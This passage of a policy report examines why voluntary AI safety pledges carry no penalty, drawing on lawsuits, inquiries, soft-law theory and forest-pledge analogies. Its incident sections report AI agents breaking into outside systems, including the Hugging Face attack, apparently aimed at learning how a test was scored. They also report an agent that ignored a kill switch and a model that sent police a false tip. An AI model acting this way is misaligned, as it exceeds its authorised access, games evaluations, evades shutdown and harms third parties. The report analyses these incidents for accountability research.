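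The complaint's title page cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law rather than SB 53, even though failing to follow internal policies sounds like an SB 53 violation. The older laws have some practical advantages. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek fines but doesn't expressly let him make a developer change its conduct. Under the older laws, he has asked for injunctions and for OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's definition of a reportable incident also mostly requires deaths, injuries or enormous damage, so an attack on another company's computers might not qualify.

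The older penalties could also be larger than SB 53's. The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). With two named defendants, 200 violations would come to $1 million, SB 53's maximum for a single violation. The total will therefore depend more on how a court counts violations than on the $2,500 figure.

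Even without a penalty, the case could produce information that the Seoul commitments never did. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) quotes Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, as saying that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, might generate "a fuller accounting of what exactly happened". But a settlement before trial could keep much of that information private. No court appears to have ruled on the allegations or issued an order since the case was filed. The FTC has also opened an inquiry into the industry.

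This route would be much harder to use for the Seoul commitments. OpenAI's alleged assurances were about what it was doing at the time, so a court can compare them with the evidence. The Seoul text is mostly about what companies intend to do, and a company's later failure to do it doesn't prove that the promise was deceptive when made. Phrases such as "as appropriate" make falsehood even harder to prove. Signatories also made the promises to governments, so a court might doubt that ordinary customers read them or chose a product because of them.

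A later claim to have kept the promises is easier to challenge as deceptive than the promises themselves. When Google said in August 2025 that it was "fulfilling" its Seoul commitments, it was describing the present, and that description could be false. An Attorney General would still have to show which commitment Google had broken, and Google has good answers to most such charges based on the text. A signatory that published no framework and never claimed to have one would be harder to pursue for deception than Google, even though it had more clearly broken its commitments.

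## The agent incidents of 2026 and the new voluntary accord

In several incidents in 2026, developers' AI agents got into other organisations' systems. One was the attack on Hugging Face, over which California sued OpenAI. The incidents led to a parliamentary hearing in Australia, a Senate investigation, a federal consumer-protection inquiry and pauses at OpenAI. None of these responses appears to have relied on the Seoul commitments. On 29 September, six developers made new voluntary promises at the White House, including a promise to hire outside auditors. The accord has no penalties, and by early December none of the six seems to have named its auditor.

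### The incidents

The largest incident happened at Hugging Face in July. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating it. They found that more than 1,200 agents had communicated without authorisation during a test and that about 700 had joined the attack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Opens OpenAI Probe Over Hugging Face Security Incident*. The agents seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked. OpenAI later said that its models had also got into accounts on four other services.

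An earlier incident became public only in September. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. In late September OpenAI also disclosed that its models had unexpectedly interacted with US government websites, including those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. It said the models had accessed only public information on those sites (Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

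Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during tests that summer, and PYMNTS reports that some of the affected organisations never noticed. In October, Anthropic's models tried to access several government sites, and one sent Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*).

### Australia's hearing and OpenAI's late warning

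OpenAI took almost three months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of training and test runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email the next day, and the news took nine days in all to reach the prime minister's office. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out these dates, which come from documents that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November.

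The Australian agency was therefore partly to blame for the delay, but OpenAI was mostly to blame. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister who had warned at Bletchley that voluntary commitments needed more accountability, met OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, in early September. But OpenAI did not formally notify the government until a week later, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

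Parliament had set up a committee on AI in August, before the government knew about the breach. On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to the committee (White, in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*). OpenAI admitted its initial responses "fell short" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026)). Kwon also said OpenAI would support a law requiring companies to report such incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

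OpenAI was not admitting to a breach of any rule, since Australian law let companies decide whether to disclose such incidents (Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*). The Seoul commitments would not have helped Australia either, because they include no promise to warn the victims of an incident. The only governments that Commitment VII singles out for fuller information are the companies' home governments, and OpenAI's is the United States.

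The committee sent the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, its early advice on 12 October. It wanted companies to be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they gave security agencies early access to them. A developer that refused would lose valuable permission to train there, whereas it can refuse AISI access without losing anything valuable.

On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a separate government review. He announced mandatory safety standards and a regulator that can impose penalties. Officials will also consider a new offence for companies that take no reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm (Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*).

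The announcement was firmer than some of the recommendations. The review advised the government only to "consider" a mandatory reporting scheme with deadlines, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The government also kept the review's findings secret, so the public can't compare the recommendations with what the officials learned.

The parliamentary committee's final report came out by 24 November (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*). Its 46 recommendations include independent evaluators inside AI companies and clear deadlines for reporting incidents. The committee also wants to stop regulators from using a company's mandatory reports as grounds for a penalty, though regulators could still investigate independently (Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026)). That would give companies less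 reason to delay reporting incidents. None of this is law yet, and the government plans to legislate in 2027.

OpenAI will probably face no penalty in Australia. Head Topics reports that OpenAI's agent broke no current law, but this is uncertain because nobody seems to have tested it. The federal police told parliament they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

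### The Senate investigation and the Federal Trade Commission

Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation into OpenAI in September. He sent Altman 16 questions to answer by 1 October. He based his case on the attack and on the METR and Redwood assessment, and accused OpenAI of recklessness for continuing its tests when it knew the agents were misbehaving. MeriTalk points out that the assessment had not established when OpenAI found out, so Hawley's main accusation still needs evidence that only OpenAI is likely to have.

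Hawley had good reason to want more information than the assessment gave. The researchers could not question the internal model responsible for 95% of the agents' attack activity, and OpenAI had redacted important details about it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, had asked OpenAI for its incident logs by 24 August and received only some of them, a week late. Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026) doubted that Hawley would do any better. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but OpenAI's late response to Casar is a fair reason for doubt.

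In response to senators' questions, OpenAI said it had already investigated thoroughly and published a detailed report. Business Standard's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) also describes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders to pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator writes safety rules. As of early December, Hawley does not appear to have published any findings.

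The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger powers. It confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating AI companies, and on 14 October it sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, first reported the subpoenas. Each is more than 50 pages long and demands documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies (The News' *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*). The FTC also reportedly plans to make senior executives testify.

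The FTC's inquiry is based on consumer protection law. The request for marketing material suggests the FTC may compare what the companies told customers with what they did, as California has in its lawsuit. The inquiry began sometime in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, so it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack prompted it. The FTC does not seem to have announced any violation by early December.

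### OpenAI's pauses

The incidents also delayed OpenAI's work. In addition to its two-week training pause in August, it paused testing in late September after an agent did not respond to a "kill switch", according to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Within days it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it was still holding back in November.

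OpenAI chose these pauses and could decide when to end them. No government appears to have ordered any of them. They still did more commercial harm than any consequence of Google's late model card or the missing frameworks, because a developer that delays its best model loses sales and gives its rivals time to catch up.

### Victims mattered more than promises

The responses to the incidents mostly fit the view that developers suffer consequences when they harm identifiable victims, but that nobody cares whether they keep their summit promises.

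| Response | What it rested on | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australian government's review | The breach of a government portal | Binding standards and a regulator promised, no penalty for OpenAI |
| Australian parliamentary inquiry | Parliament's general concern about AI, then the breach | Final report published, no change in the law |
| Hawley's investigation | The attack on Hugging Face | No published findings |
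| FTC inquiry | Federal consumer protection law | Subpoenas sent, no violation announced |
| California's lawsuit | State laws on unfair competition and public nuisance | No ruling |
| OpenAI's pauses | The incidents and its own safety standards | Two-week training pause over, one model still held back in November |

OpenAI also faces a private class action over the Hugging Face incident. The plaintiffs are suing under a Californian law against computer fraud and argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

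The best counter-example is OpenAI's slowdown in August, which was also a response to signs that Astra might meet the Critical threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had agreed to this kind of restraint in Commitment IV. But it wrote the framework before the Seoul summit, so it would probably have had the same threshold without the commitments.

California's lawsuit is a partial counter-example, because the state accuses OpenAI of not following its own policies. Those policies are still a company's promises, and they became useful to the state's lawyers once there was a victim and a law to sue under. In Britain, Chi Onwurah asked ministers after the incidents whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. Her question came closer to the Seoul promises than anything in the American or Australian responses, but she did not accuse any developer of breaking them.

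The amount of harm does not explain much either. Albanese called the Medicare breach minor, yet it produced the most ambitious plans for new law. The identity of the victim seems to have mattered more. A government that finds an agent in its own health system can write laws in response. A company that never notices an intrusion can't even complain, so a developer that stays silent about an incident may avoid the consequences altogether. This makes Australia's plan for compulsory reporting more important than it looks.

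The Seoul text was also poorly suited to these incidents. Its thresholds are for severe risks, and entering a statistics portal falls far short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The agents did the damage during research and testing, where Commitment I leaves risk assessment to the company's judgement. Consumer protection law was much easier for the FTC to use.

### The White House accord

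On 29 September President Trump and six executives signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. All six companies are also Seoul signatories, counting Google as Alphabet. Amazon and Microsoft are among the American Seoul signatories that did not sign the accord.

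In the accord, subtitled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, in areas such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking into outside systems.
2. An internal team will check that these controls work and fix any problems.
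3. An independent auditor or evaluator will assess whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work, receive the reports and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding". It had no deadlines when the companies signed it. PYMNTS notes that it has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the audits.

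| Subject | Seoul commitments | White House accord |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on risk | Companies set and explain thresholds | None in the four layers |
| A model over the limit | Do not develop or deploy it | No rule, beyond fixing problems |
| Models hacking outside systems | Not mentioned | Controls to prevent it |
| Outside checks | Explain "how, if at all," outsiders take part | An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls |
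| Oversight inside the company | Assign roles and responsibilities | An internal team and an independent board committee |
| Publication | Publish a framework and be open about using it, with exceptions | No duty to publish audits |

The accord is firmer than the Seoul text on outside checks, because it requires a company to bring in an outsider, but weaker on everything the public could see. It also has no equivalent of Commitment IV, so a company could find that its model was extremely dangerous, report this to its board and release the model anyway.

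The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to judge whether the controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what counts as intended. A monitoring system that misses most dangerous behaviour could pass the audit if its designers never meant it to catch more.

If another agent entered an Australian health portal, the company's internal team would have to fix the fault, and the board committee should hear about it. None of the four layers would require the company to tell Australia, although by early October OpenAI had apologised for its late warning about the earlier incident.

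Anthropic and OpenAI partly filled this gap on 9 November, when they joined governments including France and Canada in the Paris call for AI safety and security. The ten companies that signed agreed to provide early warnings and allow some independent tests of their models (BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*). Google and Meta did not sign, and neither did the American or Chinese government. The Paris call is also voluntary. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor in Ottawa, said he agreed with its contents but that without regulators to follow up "it will never work" (Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*).

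### The argument over self-policing

Zuckerberg presented the White House accord as a start. According to the page summary of Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House was weighing whether to make it binding. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called the accord "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but said it left questions unanswered.

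Its defenders can also argue that no federal law was on offer. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that an earlier congressional report on AI was obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". In a single afternoon, six leading developers agreed to outside audits, which Illinois won't require until 2028. If the companies do what they promised, independent auditors will check their controls more than a year before the state requires it.

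Trump also argued that it was very hard for outsiders to get into such complex models. This argument is less persuasive, because three outside researchers learned a great deal about the Hugging Face attack in six days and would have learned more if OpenAI had given them access to the main model.

Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, rejected the whole approach. He argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the public suffers the consequences of developers' unsafe decisions. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson partly agrees about liability. He has suggested that developers should be liable for harm when the agents in their cyber-security tests hack someone. But he has also warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, according to Baker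 Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

Other critics focused on the auditors. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal, and her article includes the question "Who audits the AI auditors?" Her company sells such assessments, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is still a good one. Each developer hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep its client has a reason to be lenient.

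The White House followed up on 3 December, when members of its AI task force met the six companies and agreed on the first deadlines (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting its controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker commitment on board oversight, saying only that they "will aim" for their board committees to meet by that date to review compliance.

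These dates came nine weeks after the signing. Some potential targets of AI attacks had an earlier deadline. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves.

The accord's deadlines are also harder to check than the Paris deadline, because a company can hire an auditor without naming it and keep the audit private. The public announcement about internal controls should be easier to verify, though a company could meet that commitment with very little detail.

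The task force's separate report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due around the start of February 2027, 120 days after Trump announced the group (Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)). As a vice chair, Ferguson is helping to lead the body that follows up the accord while his own agency investigates two of the companies that signed it.

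## Why summit pledges carry no penalty

No government appears to have penalised a company for breaking a Seoul commitment. The text does not specify who should judge a breach, and the governments that could have done so had reasons not to. A text with penalties would probably have attracted far fewer signatories, so getting twenty companies to sign partly depended on leaving penalties out. The main remaining penalty is damage to reputation, which has been least effective against the companies that broke their promises most clearly.

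### Why sign something nobody can enforce

Lawyers call texts like these soft law. Guzman and Meyer (2010), in *International Soft Law*, use the term for, among other things, nonbinding promises that create expectations about future conduct. They find it puzzling that governments routinely use soft law, even on subjects that matter a great deal to them, when it would be surprising for General Motors to sign an agreement with its main suppliers that no court could enforce.

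The usual explanation for using soft law is that it is quick and easy. A government can join without ratifying anything and leave without much trouble, so more governments join. This explanation fits the Seoul commitments better than it fits agreements between states, because companies can't sign treaties. To bind the original sixteen companies, Britain and South Korea would have needed sixteen contracts or new laws in several countries, and they had only six months between the Bletchley and Seoul summits. For agreements between states, Guzman and Meyer think ease explains less than people assume, because many governments can make binding agreements easily too. In a system like Britain's, the government normally controls parliament, and an American president can make some binding agreements without asking Congress.

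Penalties can also do more harm than good. When a company breaks an ordinary contract, it pays damages to the other side. When a state breaks an agreement with another state, the harm to its reputation compensates nobody, and retaliation also hurts the state that retaliates. Parties that expect some breaches may therefore prefer to avoid strong penalties. Britain was in a similar position with Google, since AISI could have lost access to the next model if the two had quarrelled over Gemini 2.5 Pro.

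Soft law also appeals to parties because it leaves them room to learn. They may be unsure whether today's rule will still make sense in a few years. Soft law lets them abandon a bad rule with little penalty, but also a good rule that has become inconvenient. On Guzman and Meyer's account, soft law is worth having if the useful departures outweigh the selfish ones. Some of the people quoted in the UK government's Seoul announcement valued this flexibility. Anna Makanju of OpenAI, for example, praised the emphasis on "refining approaches alongside the science".

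Anthropic's decision to run its tests every six months instead of every three, partly to avoid rushed work, looks like a useful departure. Its 2026 decision to drop the pause pledge is harder to classify. Anthropic presented it as a lesson from experience, but it also released the company from its most demanding promise. Under the Seoul text, the company that benefits from a departure also decides which kind it is.

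Negotiators can also ask for more substantial commitments if those commitments aren't legally binding. Commitment IV, which has no direct equivalent in the American state laws, may have come from such a trade, although the public record doesn't show the bargaining.

### Six causes, tested on the cases

Vague wording helped Google more than anyone. It could deny a breach over Gemini 2.5 Pro because the text sets no date for a model card. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turned the 2023 promises into yes-or-no questions because their wording gave no test for whether a company had done enough. But vagueness can't explain why four original signatories missed the Paris deadline without penalty, since a promise to publish a document by a known date is about as clear as such promises get. xAI also escaped any visible penalty when one of its models failed to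 meet a numerical limit.

The lack of a standing body explains more of the cases. Informal international groupings such as the G20 typically have no large bureaucracy and have become more common, according to *Preferences, Power and the Emergence of Informal Intergovernmental Organizations* (Roger, 2016). The AI summits follow this pattern. Guzman and Meyer point out that without a disinterested judge, the injured side can't credibly show that the other is at fault. PauseAI and Google read Commitment VIII differently, and nobody could settle which reading was right. METR could see that Mistral had no framework but had no authority to demand one.

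*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) rates developers' voluntary commitments as failing on every part of accountability: outsiders lack information, companies never have to justify themselves to anyone, and nobody can impose consequences. The last two points are right, but the first is too strong, because outsiders found from xAI's documents that the company had exceeded its own limit. Creating an enforcement body does not guarantee a penalty either. California's Attorney General can act under SB 53, but no penalty has followed the Midas Project's allegation of February 2026.

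The change of host mattered most for the Paris deadline. In the UK government's Seoul announcement, Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of Inflection AI, said he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" with other companies at the French summit. France left such a discussion out of the programme, and Inflection published no framework. France had not negotiated the promise and had little reason to give it time at its own summit.

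Brewster (2009) argues in *The limits of reputation on compliance* that governments care less about the distant future than states would if they behaved like long-lived individuals, because governments expect to leave office. The British government that announced the Seoul commitments lost power less than two months later. But its successor had the same officials and the same institute, and its minister avoided the question when asked about Google, so a government that had stayed in office might have been just as quiet.

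Hosts also had a reason to stay silent, because France wanted investment in AI and Britain wanted access to models from the companies it would have had to criticise. This probably wasn't the main cause, since Britain doesn't seem to have publicly asked Inflection, MiniMax or 01.ai for a framework either, and it had no obvious stake in any of them.

Opposition to regulation in the United States better explains the lack of official follow-up than the missing frameworks. Nine of the eleven American signatories had published a framework by December 2025, compared with three of the nine from other countries. Mistral, which had published nothing, is based in the European Union, which has the strictest law. Rost notes that an executive order of January 2025 revoked earlier federal requirements on AI safety. The order came only weeks before the Paris deadline, and a government that had just revoked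 binding rules was unlikely to press companies to keep voluntary commitments.

Competition is a weak excuse for a missing framework, because writing one costs little and gives rivals almost no advantage. It explains rushed releases and weakened pause pledges much better, because a company that holds back a finished model loses sales every week. Rost describes safety spending as a cost that rivals can undercut. OpenAI's slowdown in August 2026 shows that a leading company can still bear that cost for a few weeks, at least after a serious incident.

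Competitors don't police each other's pledges the way countries police trade rules. A country that faces an illegal tariff can impose one of its own, which hurts the offender and gives it a reason to stop. OpenAI's clause on careless rivals lets it respond by lowering its own safeguards, which doesn't harm the rival but puts the public at greater risk.

The lack of anyone assigned to judge breaches is the only one of the six causes present in every case. The other five mostly explain why nobody volunteered to judge them, or why a company wanted to break a particular promise.

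### A model with invented numbers

A company that thinks only about money will break a promise if it gains more than it expects to lose. The expected loss is the chance that someone detects the breach (*p*), times the chance that a penalty then follows (*q*), times the size of the penalty (*S*). If the gain is *G*, the company breaks the promise when:

*G* > *p* × *q* × *S*

The table applies this to two breaches. All the numbers are invented.

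| | Never publishing a framework | Releasing a model over a risk threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain from the breach (*G*) | $2 million | $50 million |
| Chance of detection (*p*) | 95% | 5% |
| Chance of a penalty after detection (*q*) | 5% | 50% |
| Size of the penalty (*S*) | $10 million | $200 million |
| Expected loss | $475,000 | $5 million |
| Expected loss if detection were certain | $500,000 | $100 million |

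Both companies break their promises, but better monitoring would deter only the second, whose breach is hidden. Any chance of detection above 50% would be enough to deter it. Anyone can already see that the first company's framework is missing, so making detection certain would add only $25,000 to its expected loss. To deter that company, the chance of a penalty would have to rise from 5% to about 21%, or the penalty itself from $10 million to about $42 million.

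The real frameworks fit the first column well. METR's public list made it easy to see which companies had published nothing, yet none of the eight companies without a proper framework published one between late March and December 2025. More such lists would probably have achieved little.

The second column overstates how well the Seoul commitments deter breaches, because it uses an even chance of a penalty once a breach is detected. If nobody can impose a penalty, *q* is close to zero and even perfect monitoring deters almost nothing. The size of the penalty also matters. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is less than the first company's hypothetical gain, so even a certain fine would not deter that company on its own.

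Real companies are less calculating than the companies in the model. Some late reports probably came from unfinished tests or poor planning, and many employees want their company to keep its word whatever the penalty. The penalty in the model includes fines and any loss of staff, customers or officials' trust.

### When reputation works as a penalty

*Reputation and International Law* (Guzman 2006) gives a simple model of when a state damages its reputation by breaking an agreement. Other states estimate how much that state would sacrifice to keep its word, and they revise the estimate only when its behavior surprises them. The same reasoning can apply to companies. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people expect a company with a good reputation to spend up to $10 million to keep a promise, and one with a bad reputation to spend up to $1 million.

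- If the promise costs $500,000 to keep, people expect both companies to keep it, and either would damage its reputation by breaking it.
- If it costs $3 million, only the company with the good reputation has something to lose. The other would do what everyone expected by breaking the promise, and would improve its reputation by keeping it.
- If it costs $100 million, nobody expects either company to keep it, so neither loses much by breaking it.

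This helps explain why Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card drew a letter from 60 parliamentarians, while xAI's release of Grok 4 without one drew much less protest, since people expected better of Google. It also suggests that reputation is a poor way to enforce the promise to stop a dangerous model, which is by far the most expensive promise to keep. Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and the more people share such doubts, the less a company loses by dropping the pledge. When companies argue that nobody can hold back alone, they also lower what the public expects of all of them.

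Keeping an easy promise doesn't earn much of a reputation. Guzman's example is a treaty in which Iceland and Lesotho agree not to invade each other. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were in a similar position at the Paris summit because they met the deadline with frameworks they already had.

A bad reputation also hurts a company only if someone cares about it and has something to withhold. Customers could withhold their business, but there is little sign that many of them choose a model by its safety reports. Google reported high demand for Gemini 2.5 Pro before it had published a model card. Some business customers may look more closely, but even they would have struggled to find a clearly better supplier that spring, because OpenAI and Meta were facing similar complaints. When several companies fall short together, people also come to expect further shortfalls.

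Governments have more to withhold, but have rarely withheld it. Brewster observes that countries with the worst human rights records are still invited to join new human rights treaties. Similarly, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI signed the Seoul commitments about a month after Politico reported that they had not given AISI early access, and xAI signed the White House accord in 2026 despite its record on Grok 4.

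There is a good reason for this leniency. In Brewster's example, excluding countries that missed their emissions targets from later climate agreements would harm the climate more than the original breach did. Removing Mistral from the Seoul list would likewise have released it from its other promises, and hosts want as many leading developers as possible to take part.

Brewster also complains that reputation is so hard to measure that its supporters can use it to explain any outcome. They can credit reputation when Google reports promptly on Gemini 3, and say other motives were stronger when xAI releases Grok 4 without a report. Guzman's defence is that reputation, like every other influence, matters at the margin, so it should tip decisions that are already close. That fits Google, for which a prompt report was little burden. But publishing a framework would also have been little burden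 for Mistral, and it didn't publish one. This fits Guzman's model if few people expected Mistral to publish, but without a measure of what people expected, that is the kind of explanation Brewster objects to.

### The case for voluntary pledges

The best evidence that the Seoul commitments changed anything is the timing of the companies' frameworks. Five companies published their first frameworks in February 2025, the month of the Paris deadline, and xAI published its draft that month, all without any threat of a fine. Some of them might have published a framework eventually, but it is very unlikely that six companies picked the same month by chance.

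The commitments also gave critics a text to cite. Sixty politicians could accuse Google of breaking its word to governments over its late report, whereas PauseAI could otherwise have said only that the delay was bad practice. Google felt obliged to deny the accusation, and a company that denies a breach in this way accepts that the promise still applies to it.

The pledges also helped legislators. When California's legislature passed SB 53, it treated publishing a framework as an established industry practice, which made the law easier to present as a modest step. The Seoul summit probably helped spread that practice, which already existed.

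Fewer companies would also have signed a binding text. Meta later refused to sign the EU's code of practice, and xAI signed only one chapter. Zhipu.ai seems unlikely to have accepted a British or South Korean judge of its conduct. The UK government emphasized that Chinese and Emirati companies had signed the same text as American ones. But none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework by December 2025, and only one of the two Emirati companies had.

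Voluntary promises have advantages even for companies that would have accepted a law. According to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, they let companies try different methods, use one approach across many countries, and pursue goals other than minimising legal risk. The last advantage matters in cases like that of xAI, which published a numerical limit on dishonesty that one of its models then exceeded. If a fine had depended on that number, xAI's lawyers would probably have advised against publishing one, and nobody outside the company would have noticed the problem.

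The same study warns that a public promise can make a company seem to be taking significant action when it has changed nothing. Its scores don't show how often this happens. The six highest-scoring companies all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, and may have scored well because they were already doing most of what they promised.

### Whether pledges delay regulation

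Critics' more serious worry is that pledges take the place of laws. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that soft law and binding law often work against each other, though researchers have mostly treated soft law as an alternative or a complement to binding law. A minister who doesn't want to regulate AI can point to the companies' promises instead. The British technology ministry came close to this in 2024, when it answered a question about mandatory commitments by pointing to the Seoul agreements.

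Britain still had no law on frontier AI in November 2026, which fits the critics' view. But South Korea, which co-hosted the summit and announced the same commitments, had such a law in force by January 2026. Comparing two countries can't settle the question, and these two differed in many other ways.

Records of how governments made their decisions would be better evidence of whether the pledges delayed or helped regulation. If companies told legislators that their Seoul promises made a law unnecessary, and ministers then dropped or weakened a bill for that reason, the pledges delayed regulation. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, so its submissions to Californian legislators would be a good place to look for this argument. If officials copied definitions from the pledges into their drafts, or cited broken promises as a reason to act, the pledges helped regulation. California's findings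 on SB 53 give some support to the second possibility, because they identify gaps in voluntary reporting as a problem.

Critics would also have to show that a law was likely without the pledges. This will be difficult for the White House accord of September 2026, because the speaker of the House was already calling consensus on federal AI legislation "elusive". The accord could still provide a clearer test than Seoul. If a federal bill comes close to passing and wavering members of Congress vote against it, citing the accord as their reason, critics will have much stronger evidence.

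## What happened to voluntary pledges on forests, climate and online platforms

Researchers have measured the results of several voluntary pledges that companies in other industries made long before AI developers did. Most companies that missed a pledge lost nothing. The clearest exception is in Brazil, where soy traders refused to buy from farms that had cleared rainforest. Their refusal cut deforestation by about a third on land suitable for soy, but most of the traders left the agreement in early 2026, after a state government made it expensive to stay. In Europe, online platforms could leave their voluntary codes freely and were fined only under a later law.

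### The consumer brands' promise for 2020

In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, an industry network, resolved on behalf of its 400 members to reach zero net deforestation by 2020. "Net" meant new planting could offset some clearing. The members included some of the world's largest food and household brands, which buy palm oil, soy and beef through long chains of suppliers.

The forest pledge had a deadline, like the promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit. It was much harder to check, because the companies themselves often didn't know where their ingredients came from and so couldn't tell whether they were keeping it. CDP, a non-profit that collects companies' environmental data, studied 22 of them and found that none could trace all of its palm oil, soy or cattle, according to Supply Chain Dive.

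By September 2019, Global Canopy's *Consumer Goods Forum will not achieve deforestation goal* (2019) had reported that the Forum would miss its target, and Nestlé and Procter & Gamble, the two largest companies in the industry, had said they would miss it too (ESM Magazine). A year later, the Forum launched a new initiative and admitted that its approach "was not agile enough", according to FoodNavigator's *Food giants launch new deforestation pledge after missing 2020 objectives* (2020). No member appears to have paid a penalty or lost its membership.

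Frances Seymour of the World Resources Institute, an American think tank, told Just Food that the Forum was resetting its agenda after a failure, but that the content of the new initiative was still a step forward. Even so, the members had received credit for their first promise for ten years and were then able to make another.

### How the soy traders enforced theirs

The Amazon Soy Moratorium began in 2006, after a Greenpeace report linked the American traders Cargill, Bunge and ADM to deforestation. Within months, two trade associations whose members handled 90% of the soy from the Amazon announced that those members would not buy soy grown on newly cleared land there. The pledge was initially for two years, but the associations kept renewing it and in 2016 extended it indefinitely. It originally applied to land cleared after July 2006, a cut-off date that later moved to July 2008.

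A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the checks. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil’s Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe how it worked each year:

1. The group commissioned maps of where soy was growing in the Amazon.
2. In districts with a sizeable amount of soy, it compared new fields with the government's satellite record of cleared forest.
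3. It used a public land registry, and sometimes field visits, to find out whose farm it was.
4. It drew up a list of farms in violation, which traders had to check before buying.

Independent auditors also reviewed the traders' supplier lists every year, according to Associated Press' *Brazil soy industry’s exit from moratorium on using Amazon land could spur* (2026). A farmer who cleared forest for soy therefore risked losing nearly every large buyer at once. This risk did not depend on court fines or on any promise by the farmer.

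### What the moratorium achieved

Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues (2015) found in *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* that nearly 30% of new soy fields in the Amazon replaced forest in the two years before the moratorium. By 2014 the figure was about 1%, although farmers had planted another 1.3 million hectares of soy there. In the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna region the moratorium did not cover, 11% to 23% of each year's new soy replaced native vegetation between 2007 and 2013.

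They also compared the moratorium with Brazilian law. In the state of Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy farms had illegally cleared forest during the moratorium, while traders had excluded only 115 for breaking its rules. They concluded that farmers were more likely to respect the traders' rule than the law. The comparison makes the moratorium look slightly more effective than it was, because the law covers a whole property and the moratorium covered only the part planted with soy. A farmer could illegally clear one field for cattle, grow soy on another and still sell the soy without breaking the moratorium.

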